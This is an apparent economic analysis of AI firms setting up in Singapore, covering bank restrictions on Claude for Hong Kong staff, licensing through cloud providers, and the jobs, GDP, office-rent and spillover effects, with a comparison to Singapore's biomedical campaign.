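Employees of a multinational bank normally use AI models through the bank's contract with the supplier, not through personal accounts. The bank connects the model to its internal platform and lets staff pick from a menu of approved models. Whether someone in Hong Kong may use the model then depends on the wording of that contract and how the bank's lawyers read it. International firms in Hong Kong had been able to use American models through their corporate networks, according to FStech's *JP Morgan blocks Hong Kong staff from accessing Anthropic AI models*. Some bankers in Hong Kong therefore had Claude at work although Anthropic didn't offer it to the public there.

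An AI developer's rules still apply when a customer buys its model through a cloud provider. To buy Claude from Microsoft, a customer needs a billing account in a country or region where Anthropic sells its models. Amazon's customers accept the developer's licence when they first use an outside company's model, according to AWS's *Request access to models*. The rules differ between developers. Microsoft lists Hong Kong as a place where it sells Codestral, a programming model from the French company Mistral, so a Hong Kong company can buy Codestral from Microsoft even though it can't buy Claude there.

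The Decoder reported that Anthropic's ban on majority Chinese-owned companies also applies to customers of cloud providers. The same rule covers companies whose majority owners are headquartered in any unsupported region, including Hong Kong. Read literally, the rule would bar the Singapore subsidiary of a Hong Kong family business from using Claude, but not the Singapore branch of an American bank. Opening an office in Singapore therefore solves the access problem for foreign multinationals but not for many of Hong Kong's own companies.

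Customers in Singapore also have more control over where their data goes. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* says customers in Asia-Pacific can keep their data in Singapore, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia. This presumably applies to some older Claude models, since in October Anthropic was still promising to bring its frontier models to servers in Singapore.

### The firms whose staff lost Claude

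Goldman Sachs was the first large bank known to have removed Claude from its Hong Kong office, its main Asia-Pacific hub. Its bankers had used the model through an internal platform and lost access in the weeks before 29 April 2026, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Goldman cuts access to Anthropic's Claude for Hong Kong bankers, source says*. The Financial Times reported that Goldman had consulted Anthropic, interpreted its contract strictly and concluded that staff in Hong Kong should not use any Anthropic product. An Anthropic spokesperson told the newspaper that Claude had never been officially "supported" in the city.

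By mid-June, JPMorgan Chase had also cut off its Hong Kong staff's access to Claude, three people told the Financial Times (Reuters, *JPMorgan blocks Anthropic AI access for Hong Kong staff, FT reports*, 2026). Staff in other countries could still use it. Only one source gave a reason, which was the wording of the usage terms in the bank's licence, according to Private Banker International. The decision became public in the same month that Washington restricted Anthropic's newest models, but JPMorgan's reported reason was its own contract. Stanciuc (2026), in *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff*, stressed that the bank had not rejected the model over its quality.

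The third case is the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. In early August, it stopped giving Claude to staff based in Hong Kong or travelling through China, after temporarily losing access to its corporate account. OKX said some employees in Hong Kong may not have fully complied with Anthropic's regional policy, according to now財經's *加密貨幣交易所OKX禁駐港員工使用Claude*. The account was working again by the time the story appeared.

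| Company | When Hong Kong staff lost Claude | Reported reason | What staff could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | By late April 2026 | A strict reading of its contract | ChatGPT and Gemini, both already on the internal platform |
| JPMorgan Chase | By mid-June 2026 | Usage terms in its licence, according to one source | Presumably the other models on its approved list |
| OKX | Early August 2026 | Breaches of Anthropic's regional policy | Other models, to which OKX redirects requests |

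The banks seem to have acted out of caution, whereas OKX acted only after its account had stopped working. Anthropic probably suspended that account, which would mean it had begun to enforce a rule that some customers had been interpreting loosely. Other banks with similar contracts have good reason to check them. Reuters could not confirm in April whether any had already done so.

Businesses in Hong Kong can also have access that consumers lack. Goldman's bankers there still had ChatGPT in April, although OpenAI doesn't offer it to the public in Hong Kong. Goldman declined to comment, so it is unclear why the bank treated the two suppliers differently, but its contract with OpenAI may have different wording.

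### What the loss means at work

Bloomberg spoke to a trader at a global bank in Hong Kong whose team had lost access to Anthropic's models. AI had changed how the team builds and runs its trading systems and had let staff develop and test ideas faster. The trader and colleagues now worry about falling behind competitors who still have Claude, 信報財經新聞 reported. Neither the trader nor the bank is named, so this may be one of the cases above.

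The worry is reasonable, but the loss hasn't been measured. A team that tests ten trading ideas a week with Claude may test nearly as many with ChatGPT or Gemini after a few weeks of adjustment. The problem would be bigger for a bank that had built its own tools on Claude. In February Goldman's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, said the bank was developing agents with Anthropic to automate a growing range of its work. If those agents run on Claude, Goldman would have to keep them from its staff in Hong Kong or build a second version on another model.

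Computer security is another concern. In April, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's de facto central bank, contacted major banks about Mythos, the Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws, and reminded them to update their risk assessments. A criminal with a similar model could attack a bank in Hong Kong as easily as one in Singapore. A global bank's security team in New York can use Claude to look for weaknesses, but a local bank in Hong Kong would need a different supplier.

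### Has anyone moved to Singapore?

None of these three companies is reported to have moved staff or functions to Singapore because of Claude. The evidence so far consists of lost access, predictions and a trader's fear. Private Banker International wrote in June that the loss of leading AI models could complicate Hong Kong's efforts to strengthen its role as an international financial centre. In *Hong Kong must wake up to the cold hard geopolitics of AI* (July 2026), Bernard Chan, a Hong Kong businessman and former government adviser, argued that the city should make sure it has access to the technologies shaping global finance.

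JPMorgan isn't a clear exception. It restricted Claude in Hong Kong in June, and in December one of its executives praised Singapore's ecosystem as the reason for the bank's heavy investment there. But the executive didn't mention moving anyone from Hong Kong, and the bank has invested in Singapore for decades.

A large relocation seems unlikely while other good models are available. Bankers who arrange share sales for mainland companies need to be near their clients and the exchange. Software teams are easier to move, but a bank could instead give its next project to developers in Singapore and leave vacancies in Hong Kong unfilled, without publicly citing access to Claude. The best way to detect such a shift would be to compare several years of job advertisements for the same roles in both cities.

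Anthropic has little reason to open a sales office in Hong Kong, where it doesn't sell Claude. A startup whose product runs on Claude must also follow Anthropic's terms, so it would struggle to serve customers in Hong Kong unless it also offered another model. Singapore's incentives probably matter less to such a startup than being allowed to sell to local customers.

### Chinese models and Hong Kong's own programmes

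Hong Kong has good substitutes in open-weight Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and American restrictions have made them look better. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, argued in June that cutting non-Americans off from Anthropic's latest models only drew the world's attention to China's open alternatives. This is a fair point, but it applies equally to Singapore, which the June order also affected. Singapore's banks and public agencies already use Chinese models, and in ordinary times Singapore has a wider choice of models, so the Chinese ones give Hong Kong a fallback rather than an advantage.

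The Hong Kong government has spent heavily on computing power and research. Its 2024 budget set aside HK$3 billion over three years to subsidise use of a supercomputing centre at Cyberport, a government-owned technology park, and its 2025 budget added HK$1 billion for an AI research institute. The total, roughly S$650 million, is of the same order as the more than S$1 billion that Singapore has promised for public AI research up to 2030, though the two sums cover different things. In March 2026, a mainland company won the tender to build another supercomputing hub in the Northern Metropolis, a development area near the border with Shenzhen, according to Caixin Global.

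A research centre led by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology has built a local model on DeepSeek, much as Singapore's SEA-LION builds on Qwen. Civil servants have tried a writing assistant based on it. Hong Kong's universities also recruit easily from the mainland, and an engineer can visit a customer or factory in Shenzhen and return the same day. For a company with mostly Chinese customers, that matters more than access to Claude.

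### Company recruitment and the stock market

Bloomberg counted 40-odd companies in Singapore but published no count for Hong Kong, and the city's official figures aren't comparable. InvestHK, the government's investment promotion agency, counts the overseas and mainland companies in any industry that it has helped to set up or expand in the city. A separate office for "strategic enterprises" concentrates on a few fields, including AI and data science, but it also counts expansions, so a company can add to Hong Kong's results by enlarging an office it has had for years. Bloomberg's count has the same weakness if it includes other companies like Databricks, but it covers only AI firms and counts them whether or not the government helped them. It's quite possible that Hong Kong attracted more Chinese AI companies than Singapore in 2026, since Bloomberg found few in Singapore.

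Hong Kong aims to remain the preferred gateway for mainland firms that want to raise capital and expand in Southeast Asia, according to *Singapore and Hong Kong are partners in Chinese firms’ ASEAN push* (Gagua, 2026), an article that seems to have been produced with InvestHK. Many of those firms will use both cities, as the title implies.

Hong Kong's greatest strength in AI is its stock market. SenseTime, an AI company that grew out of a laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, listed there in December 2021. Zhipu, the Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, and its competitor MiniMax followed in January 2026, each raising more than US$500 million. Singapore's exchange has no comparable AI listings. In mid-2026, a Chinese crackdown on offshore brokerages and cross-border capital flows raised doubts about Hong Kong's position, but *China's capital crackdown* (Gupta and Lim, 2026)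 reported that analysts expected little damage and perhaps even a benefit.

Singapore is the better base for people who use or sell American AI, but a change of policy at OpenAI or Anthropic could quickly narrow that lead. For Chinese AI companies, the choice depends on what they need. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore to reach foreign customers, but later considered a stock market listing in Hong Kong.

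## What the offices add to Singapore's economy

Pushan Dutt, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Bloomberg that the frontier labs may do little in the short term to spread innovation and knowledge to the rest of Singapore's economy, 信報財經新聞 reported. But he said the benefits could far exceed the jobs the labs create directly if the labs, or local adoption of AI more generally, help Singapore's banks, hospitals and manufacturers use the technology.

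An AI office pays staff and rents space. It may also produce spillovers, which are gains to local firms or workers that nobody pays the company for, and its customers may become more productive. Pay and rent are easy to estimate and small compared with Singapore's economy. Higher productivity among customers could be worth much more, but a good part of it would probably happen without a local office.

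### Jobs and pay

Most of the companies don't say how many people they employ in Singapore, but figures are available for eight that opened, expanded or announced an office in 2026.

| Company | Latest staff figure | Planned staff |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks | 250 | 500 |
| OpenAI | 50 to 70 | 200 |
| Mistral | 40 to 99 | 200 |
| Plaud | 100 | 150 |
| PhysicsX | Unknown | 100 |
| Harvey | Unknown | 32 |
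| Klaviyo | 25 | 25, with no published target |
| Cequence | Unknown | 5 |
| Total | 465 to 544 | About 1,200 |

The planned total of 1,200 jobs counts all of Mistral's Asia-Pacific jobs as being in Singapore, and some of the plans run until 2029. But it leaves out Anthropic, Cursor and about 30 other companies. Singapore had roughly 214,000 technology professionals in 2024, so the planned jobs would equal about 0.6 per cent of that workforce.

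Many of these jobs do not add to total employment. Unemployment in Singapore is low, so an engineer who joins Databricks probably already had a job. The engineer gets a pay rise, and the economy gains whatever extra they produce in the new job. Recruits from abroad enlarge the workforce and pay tax and rent in Singapore, but they receive most of the benefit of their salaries themselves.

The offices are a kind of investment that Singapore increasingly depends on. Headquarters and professional services already made up well over half of companies' business spending commitments in 2025. That share understates the importance of a chip factory, because the commitments cover running costs such as wages and rent, and EDB counts spending on buildings and machinery separately.

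Few of the workers who lose their jobs when factories leave will get the new jobs at AI companies. The bread maker Gardenia cut 141 jobs when it moved its bakery operations to Malaysia, and the drinks company Yeo Hiap Seng laid off 25 plant employees in March, according to reports that Leow cites. Gardenia cut almost as many jobs as Plaud plans to have in the city. A baker is unlikely to become a forward-deployed engineer, so even if the new jobs match the lost ones in number, they will mostly go to different households.

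### A worked example

Suppose, as a round-number illustration, that 40 offices employ 50 people each, or 2,000 in total, and pay them an average of S$200,000 a year. Fifty is probably too high for a typical office today, but if the eight companies above carry out their plans, the other 32 offices would need only about 25 people each to reach that total.

For comparison, Singapore's GDP in 2025 was roughly S$770 billion at 2024 prices. This estimate applies 2025 growth of 5.0 per cent to 2024 GDP of about S$731 billion, both reported by the trade ministry, MTI (2026).

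| Item | Calculation | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 2,000 people × S$200,000 | S$400 million |
| Income tax on those wages | 2,000 × about S$21,000, before reliefs | S$42 million |
| Office rent | 200,000 sq ft × S$12.50 × 12 months | S$30 million |
| A 0.1 per cent gain in national output | 0.1 per cent × S$770 billion | S$770 million |

The wage bill equals about 0.05 per cent of GDP, so a 0.1 per cent gain in output would be worth almost twice as much. The tax comes out of the wages, so adding the two amounts would count it twice.

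Even this comparison overstates the gain from wages, because it counts the whole wage bill. If the same 2,000 people would otherwise have earned S$150,000 each in Singapore, their pay would rise by only S$100 million, and the 0.1 per cent gain would be worth nearly eight times as much. But the calculation leaves out company profits. A regional headquarters that books sales from across Asia could pay a useful amount of corporate tax in Singapore, although a loss-making startup would pay none.

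Grab says its Claude-based sales assistant saves time equal to the work of about 77 full-time employees. If each costs S$100,000 a year, that is worth S$7.7 million, and Singapore would need about 100 savings of that size to reach 0.1 per cent, or S$770 million. That is a lot for a country with a limited number of large companies, but it is conceivable given how many banks, hospitals and agencies there already use AI. The saved hours would also have to go into other useful work. If Grab's sales staff simply finish earlier, they are better off, but the company's output stays the same.

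### How much depends on a local office

Companies and courts in Singapore adopted AI well before many of their suppliers opened offices there. The courts already used Harvey's software, OCBC used Cognition's, and Singapore ranked second in the world for use of Claude per head months before Anthropic arrived. This is consistent with Dutt's argument, which covers local adoption as well as the AI companies themselves.

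The offices should therefore get credit only for adoption that they bring forward or improve. If AI would add 0.5 per cent to national output every year in any case, the offices would have to speed up that process by about ten weeks to raise output by 0.1 per cent. They might well speed up adoption at a bank whose security staff won't approve a product until they have met the people behind it, but they would make no difference to a design studio that buys a subscription online.

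Small firms may get the least extra help, although they have the most to gain from it. In *Adoption is not capability*, Sopri (2026) cites a study of 1,500 Singapore firms in which three-quarters of small and medium-sized financial companies said they used AI, as did a majority in healthcare and manufacturing. Those shares are far above the government's figure of 14.5 per cent for all small and medium-sized firms in 2024. Amazon's cloud business, which sells AI, commissioned the study, and "using AI" can range from rebuilding a warehouse system to asking a chatbot for a slogan. According to Sopri, many of the firms depend on one person for all of their AI capability, and they may lose it if that person leaves.

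A forward-deployed engineer could help such a firm, but at Databricks' advertised pay, six weeks of one engineer's time costs almost S$29,000 in salary alone. Suppliers will naturally send their engineers to banks and telecoms companies first. Small firms are more likely to get help from local consultants. One of these, Temus, a technology company set up by state investor Temasek, is hiring 50 specialists to work on customers' projects, according to IMDA. Even Temus intends to start with high-value sectors such as finance and healthcare.

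There is some evidence that adopting AI can lead customers to innovate, which would justify more optimism about spillovers than Dutt's forecast. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) used the dates on which firms installed AI products to compare adopters with non-adopters. Adopters later patented more, and other inventors cited their new patents more often. The effect was not concentrated among large or high-tech firms. But firms choose when to install AI, and one that is about to expand its research may buy the software for that reason. The study also measures the effect of having AI, regardless of where the supplier's staff work.

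### Why the GDP figures won't settle it

Singapore's economy is growing unusually fast, and AI is one of the main reasons, but the new offices contribute little to that growth. In February the government expected the economy to grow by 2 to 4 per cent in 2026. In August it raised the forecast to between 4.5 and 5.5 per cent, citing faster global investment in AI (MTI, 2026), and in November it raised it again to around 6 per cent. Xinhua's *Singapore raises 2026 GDP growth forecast to around 6 pct* (2026) attributes the November increase to faster-than-expected construction of data centres worldwide. Singapore's factories make chips and precision equipment for these data centres, and its wholesalers trade in the machinery.

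Growth of 6 per cent is three percentage points above the middle of the February forecast, a difference of about S$23 billion. That is almost 60 times the wage bill in the example, though only some of it is due to AI. The 6 per cent figure doesn't prove that recruiting AI companies has worked, because it includes growth from chip manufacturing, which their offices don't do.

A gain of 0.1 per cent would also be too small to see in the national accounts. MTI first put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 5.9 per cent, but by November the official figure was 6.4 per cent, a revision five times as large as the gain. In *Now you see it, now you don’t*, Khanna (2026) reports the Nobel laureate economist Michael Spence's argument that the benefits of AI may barely show up in economic statistics. If a hospital's AI system gives patients a correct diagnosis a week sooner, they are better off,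 but GDP may hardly change.

Customer data would be better evidence. Researchers could compare how long firms took to move from a trial to daily use before and after their supplier opened in Singapore, and compare both times with those of firms whose supplier has no office there. EDB is well placed to collect the data because it already deals with most of the suppliers and could ask for the figures when it grants an incentive.

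### Office space and rents

In the second quarter of 2026, AI firms of various sizes left coworking spaces for their own offices, according to CBRE's *Singapore Grade A Office Market Records Sixth Consecutive Quarter of Rental Growth* (2026). David McKellar, CBRE's head of leasing in Singapore, said these companies had been "incubating" in the city for two to three years. This supports the suspicion that some of the 40-odd openings in Bloomberg's count were existing teams moving into better offices. McKellar sees the moves as a sign of medium- to long-term commitment, which is reasonable, though CBRE earns money when companies sign leases.

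Occupied office space in Singapore grew by nearly 549,000 square feet in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 96,875 in all of 2025. Rashiwala (2026), in *Net demand for Singapore office space doubles in Q3*, attributes the demand to professional services, technology (including AI) and finance. There is no separate total for AI companies, but individual cases give some idea of their share. Databricks added about 24,000 square feet, and Plaud's new headquarters has 15,000. Together they account for about 7 per cent of the growth, if all of Plaud's space is additional. OpenAI's five floors in Shaw Tower would equal another 18 per cent if it signs the lease.

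A company that moves from a coworking space to its own office may add less to these figures than its new lease suggests. The coworking operator still rents the old space, so the statistics already counted it as occupied and won't show a vacancy if the desks are left empty.

CBRE estimates that prime rents rose to S$12.50 per square foot a month in the second quarter. *Singapore CBD office rents enter sixth year of post-pandemic growth* (Khan, 2026) gives S$12.19 for the slightly different set of buildings that the consultancy JLL tracks. AI companies contributed to the increase, but the shortage of space was probably more important. In the third quarter alone, owners withdrew about 775,000 square feet of offices, mostly for redevelopment. That is more than the growth in occupied space since January.

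Higher rents are also a poor measure of what the country gains. A tenant who fills an empty floor brings the landlord new income, but when a local accounting firm pays more to renew its lease because an AI company wanted the same floor, the extra money moves from the firm to the landlord.

AI could eventually reduce the demand for offices. *More layoffs, higher productivity or a bust?* (Mah, 2026) describes four scenarios that the consultancy Cushman & Wakefield modelled. In the baseline, companies take up 4.7 million square feet of prime space between 2026 and 2030. Large productivity gains raise that only to 4.8 million, and an AI investment bust lowers it to 4.3 million. In the worst case, AI replaces so many workers that take-up falls to 3.6 million, and the number of office workers shrinks every year from 2027 to 2030, by 69,000 in total.

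The consultancy puts the probability of the worst case at only 5 per cent, and Mah reported that AI had not yet caused widespread downsizing in the industry. But 69,000 lost jobs would be more than 30 times the 2,000 in the worked example. If the AI companies are very successful with their customers, their effect on employment will depend far more on what those customers do than on how many people the AI companies hire.

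### What studies of spillovers have found

The best-known evidence that a new employer makes its neighbours more productive comes from American factories. *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2010) studied 47 openings of very large plants. Plants usually go where business is already promising, so the study compared each county that won a plant with the counties that narrowly lost it, which a trade magazine had named. Five years later, existing factories in the winning counties produced about 12 per cent more from the same inputs than those in the losing counties.

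The gains were larger in factories whose workers and technology were similar to the new plant's, and they varied widely from case to case. Wages in the winning counties also rose, so some of the existing factories' gains went to their workers.

*The Effects of Foreign Multinationals on Workers and Firms in the United States* (Setzler and Tintelnot, 2021) is closer to Singapore's situation because it covers foreign companies in every industry. Setzler and Tintelnot used tax records that link American workers to their employers. When workers moved from a domestic firm to a foreign multinational, their pay rose by about 7 per cent on average, and by more if they were skilled. To measure the effect on other workers, the researchers used the tendency of foreign companies to settle near others from the same country. Each job at a foreign multinational raised the total wages of local workers by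 about US$13,400 a year, and roughly two-thirds of that came from indirect effects, such as growth at domestic firms nearby.

If that figure applied in Singapore, 2,000 jobs would raise local wages by US$26.8 million a year, or about S$34 million. That would be a worthwhile gain, but it is less than a tenth of the offices' own wage bill and less than 0.005 per cent of GDP.

No comparable estimate exists for Singapore's new AI offices, most of which are less than a year old. The closest study of AI itself, *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025), used 460 million job records to track AI workers as they moved among more than 16,000 US companies between 2010 and 2023. It estimated how each company's output depended on its own resources and on the AI investments of the companies it hired from, and found that companies benefited substantially from the other companies' investments.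 It is hard to rule out that well-run companies simply attract better AI staff, but the result is plausible because people take what they know with them when they change jobs.

There is good reason to doubt that the 12 per cent from American factories would carry over to a sales office in Singapore. A car plant buys parts from dozens of local suppliers and teaches them to meet its standards, whereas an AI office buys furniture, meals and legal advice. The American plants were also large relative to the local economy, with output equal to nearly 9 per cent of their county's manufacturing, while all the AI offices together may employ 1 per cent of Singapore's technology workers.

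The most valuable knowledge in an AI company is how to train a frontier model, and very few people in Singapore have it. Anthropic's local staff were never told how, so they can't teach others. But they know how to get a model working inside a bank, which is probably more useful to Singapore's economy because the country has many banks and no company that trains frontier models on OpenAI's scale. This kind of knowledge spreads when people change jobs, which they can do in a small city without moving house. So spillovers are most likely from forward-deployed engineers and labs that work with universities, and least likely from account managers.

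### Bidding for staff, and training them

Lin William Cong, a finance professor at Nanyang Technological University, worries that local employers face "a bidding war against the very vendors selling them software" (*Why hosting US and Chinese AI giants is only step one*, NTU, 2026). A hospital that wants its own AI team has to compete with OpenAI for engineers, and if it loses, it may have to buy more from OpenAI. The result could be what Cong calls an enclave economy, in which a small group of highly paid people serve foreign markets and domestic firms can no longer afford to employ them.

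Cong says Chinese companies offer people with AI doctorates S$150,000 to S$273,000 a year. Ang gave the same numbers in US dollars, which would make the pay about 28 per cent higher, so one of them probably got the currency wrong. Even the salaries in Singapore dollars are hard for a local startup to match.

The eight companies plan 1,200 jobs, equal to almost a quarter of Singapore's AI practitioners. There are only about 5,000 practitioners now, judging by the government's goal of tripling their number to 15,000. The planned jobs equal less than 1% of the country's 214,000 technology professionals, so competition for workers looks much more serious in AI than across the technology workforce. Some of the jobs are in sales, and some will go to people from abroad. But employers do face competition for the few hundred people in Singapore who can both build an AI system and explain it to a hospital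 manager.

The newcomers also train people, for example through OpenAI's bootcamp for software engineers. Cong will judge the labs partly by whether their Singaporean engineers move on to run AI at local banks within five years. If that happens often, a bank that loses an engineer in 2026 can hire a better one by 2031. But engineers must eventually leave the labs, and banks must pay enough to attract them. Large banks probably can, but a small manufacturer may wait much longer for such a hire.

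Cong wants the government to make joint work with local organisations a condition of entry, by tying incentives, data and subsidised computing to shared development and open publication. This is sensible for research labs that want access to hospital data. It would have little effect on a startup with five salespeople that never asked for an incentive, and a strict version could drive away companies that would have trained people anyway. Cong directs a new institute that hopes to work with the arriving labs, and so could benefit from the proposal.

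Data on local hiring do not yet show any damage. The Business Times reported LinkedIn figures in which AI use was associated with faster headcount growth at Singapore firms of all sizes. Headcount at mid-sized Singapore firms grew by an average of 2.3 per cent, second only to Germany's 3.5 per cent. But growing firms have more money to spend on AI, so growth may lead to AI use rather than result from it. An average across the whole economy could also mask hiring difficulties at individual employers, such as a hospital that has spent months looking for a data scientist.

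### Money for startups

Eco-Business' *Singapore dominates Southeast Asia AI funding as investment surges* reports that Singapore-based companies receive nearly all the funding in Southeast Asia for what investors call "native AI" startups, and that the 2026 total has already passed 2025's. Larger deals with more mature companies account for the increase.

A few such deals can dominate the total in a small market. The latest rounds of Manus and PixVerse together come to about S$1.2 billion. Chinese founders started both companies and then moved or extended them to Singapore. If the regional figures include these rounds, the growth is weak evidence of how startups that began in the city are doing. The companies also don't have to spend the money there. PixVerse could use most of its new funding to rent computing power in other countries.

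Singapore's startups were doing well before the AI companies came. The city rose from 16th in a global ranking of startup centres in 2020 to fourth in 2025, according to Singapore Business Review's *Singapore jumps from 16th to 4th in global startup rankings* (2026). The new offices could help if some of their employees leave to start companies, which is how many technology clusters grew. That usually takes years, so any effect would not appear in the 2026 figures.

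### The biomedical precedent

Singapore has tried something similar before. In 2000 the government began a campaign to make biomedical science a pillar of its economy, alongside electronics, chemicals and engineering. It opened Biopolis, a research park in One-North, in 2003, after spending about S$500 million on the first phase. It paid for public research institutes, sent students abroad for doctorates and recruited famous scientists. Public research budgets included S$3.7 billion for biomedical work from 2011 to 2015 and another S$4 billion for the next five years.

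The campaign attracted large drug companies. Novartis opened an institute for tropical diseases, and Eli Lilly and GlaxoSmithKline set up research teams. Several of the best-known arrivals later left. Lilly closed its drug discovery centre in 2010, and Novartis announced in 2016 that it would move its institute to California. Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins, two prominent American cancer geneticists, came in 2006. They left for Houston in 2011, after the government began to tie more research money to industry's needs.

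The factories lasted better. Biomedical manufacturing output rose from about S$6 billion in 2000 to more than S$20 billion in 2010. Companies are reluctant to move a drug plant because it is expensive to build and regulators must approve each site before it can supply their market. Singapore also kept its research institutes, its hospitals' experience with clinical trials and many of the people it had trained.

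Turning discoveries into local companies proved harder. S*BIO, a Singapore firm that EDB's investment arm helped to found, discovered a drug for myelofibrosis, a rare bone marrow cancer. An American company bought the drug, which US regulators approved in 2022, and the buyer got most of the commercial benefit.

AI offices are more like the laboratories that left than the factories that stayed, because they have short leases and their most valuable equipment is in data centres elsewhere. A head office that wants to cut costs could close one in a month. The research labs are most at risk of closing, because DeepMind or AMI could do the same work in London or Paris. Sales offices and teams of forward-deployed engineers serve customers in Singapore and the surrounding region, so they have more reason to stay as long as those customers keep paying.

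The government also appears to be risking less this time. Its roughly S$1 billion for AI research goes mostly to public institutes and students, who will remain useful even if some companies leave. The few disclosed awards suggest that the state has paid the newcomers little to come. If so, it doesn't need a large return from each office to justify the spending. The biomedical campaign took more than ten years to show which investments would last, so it is too early to judge the AI offices that opened in 2026.
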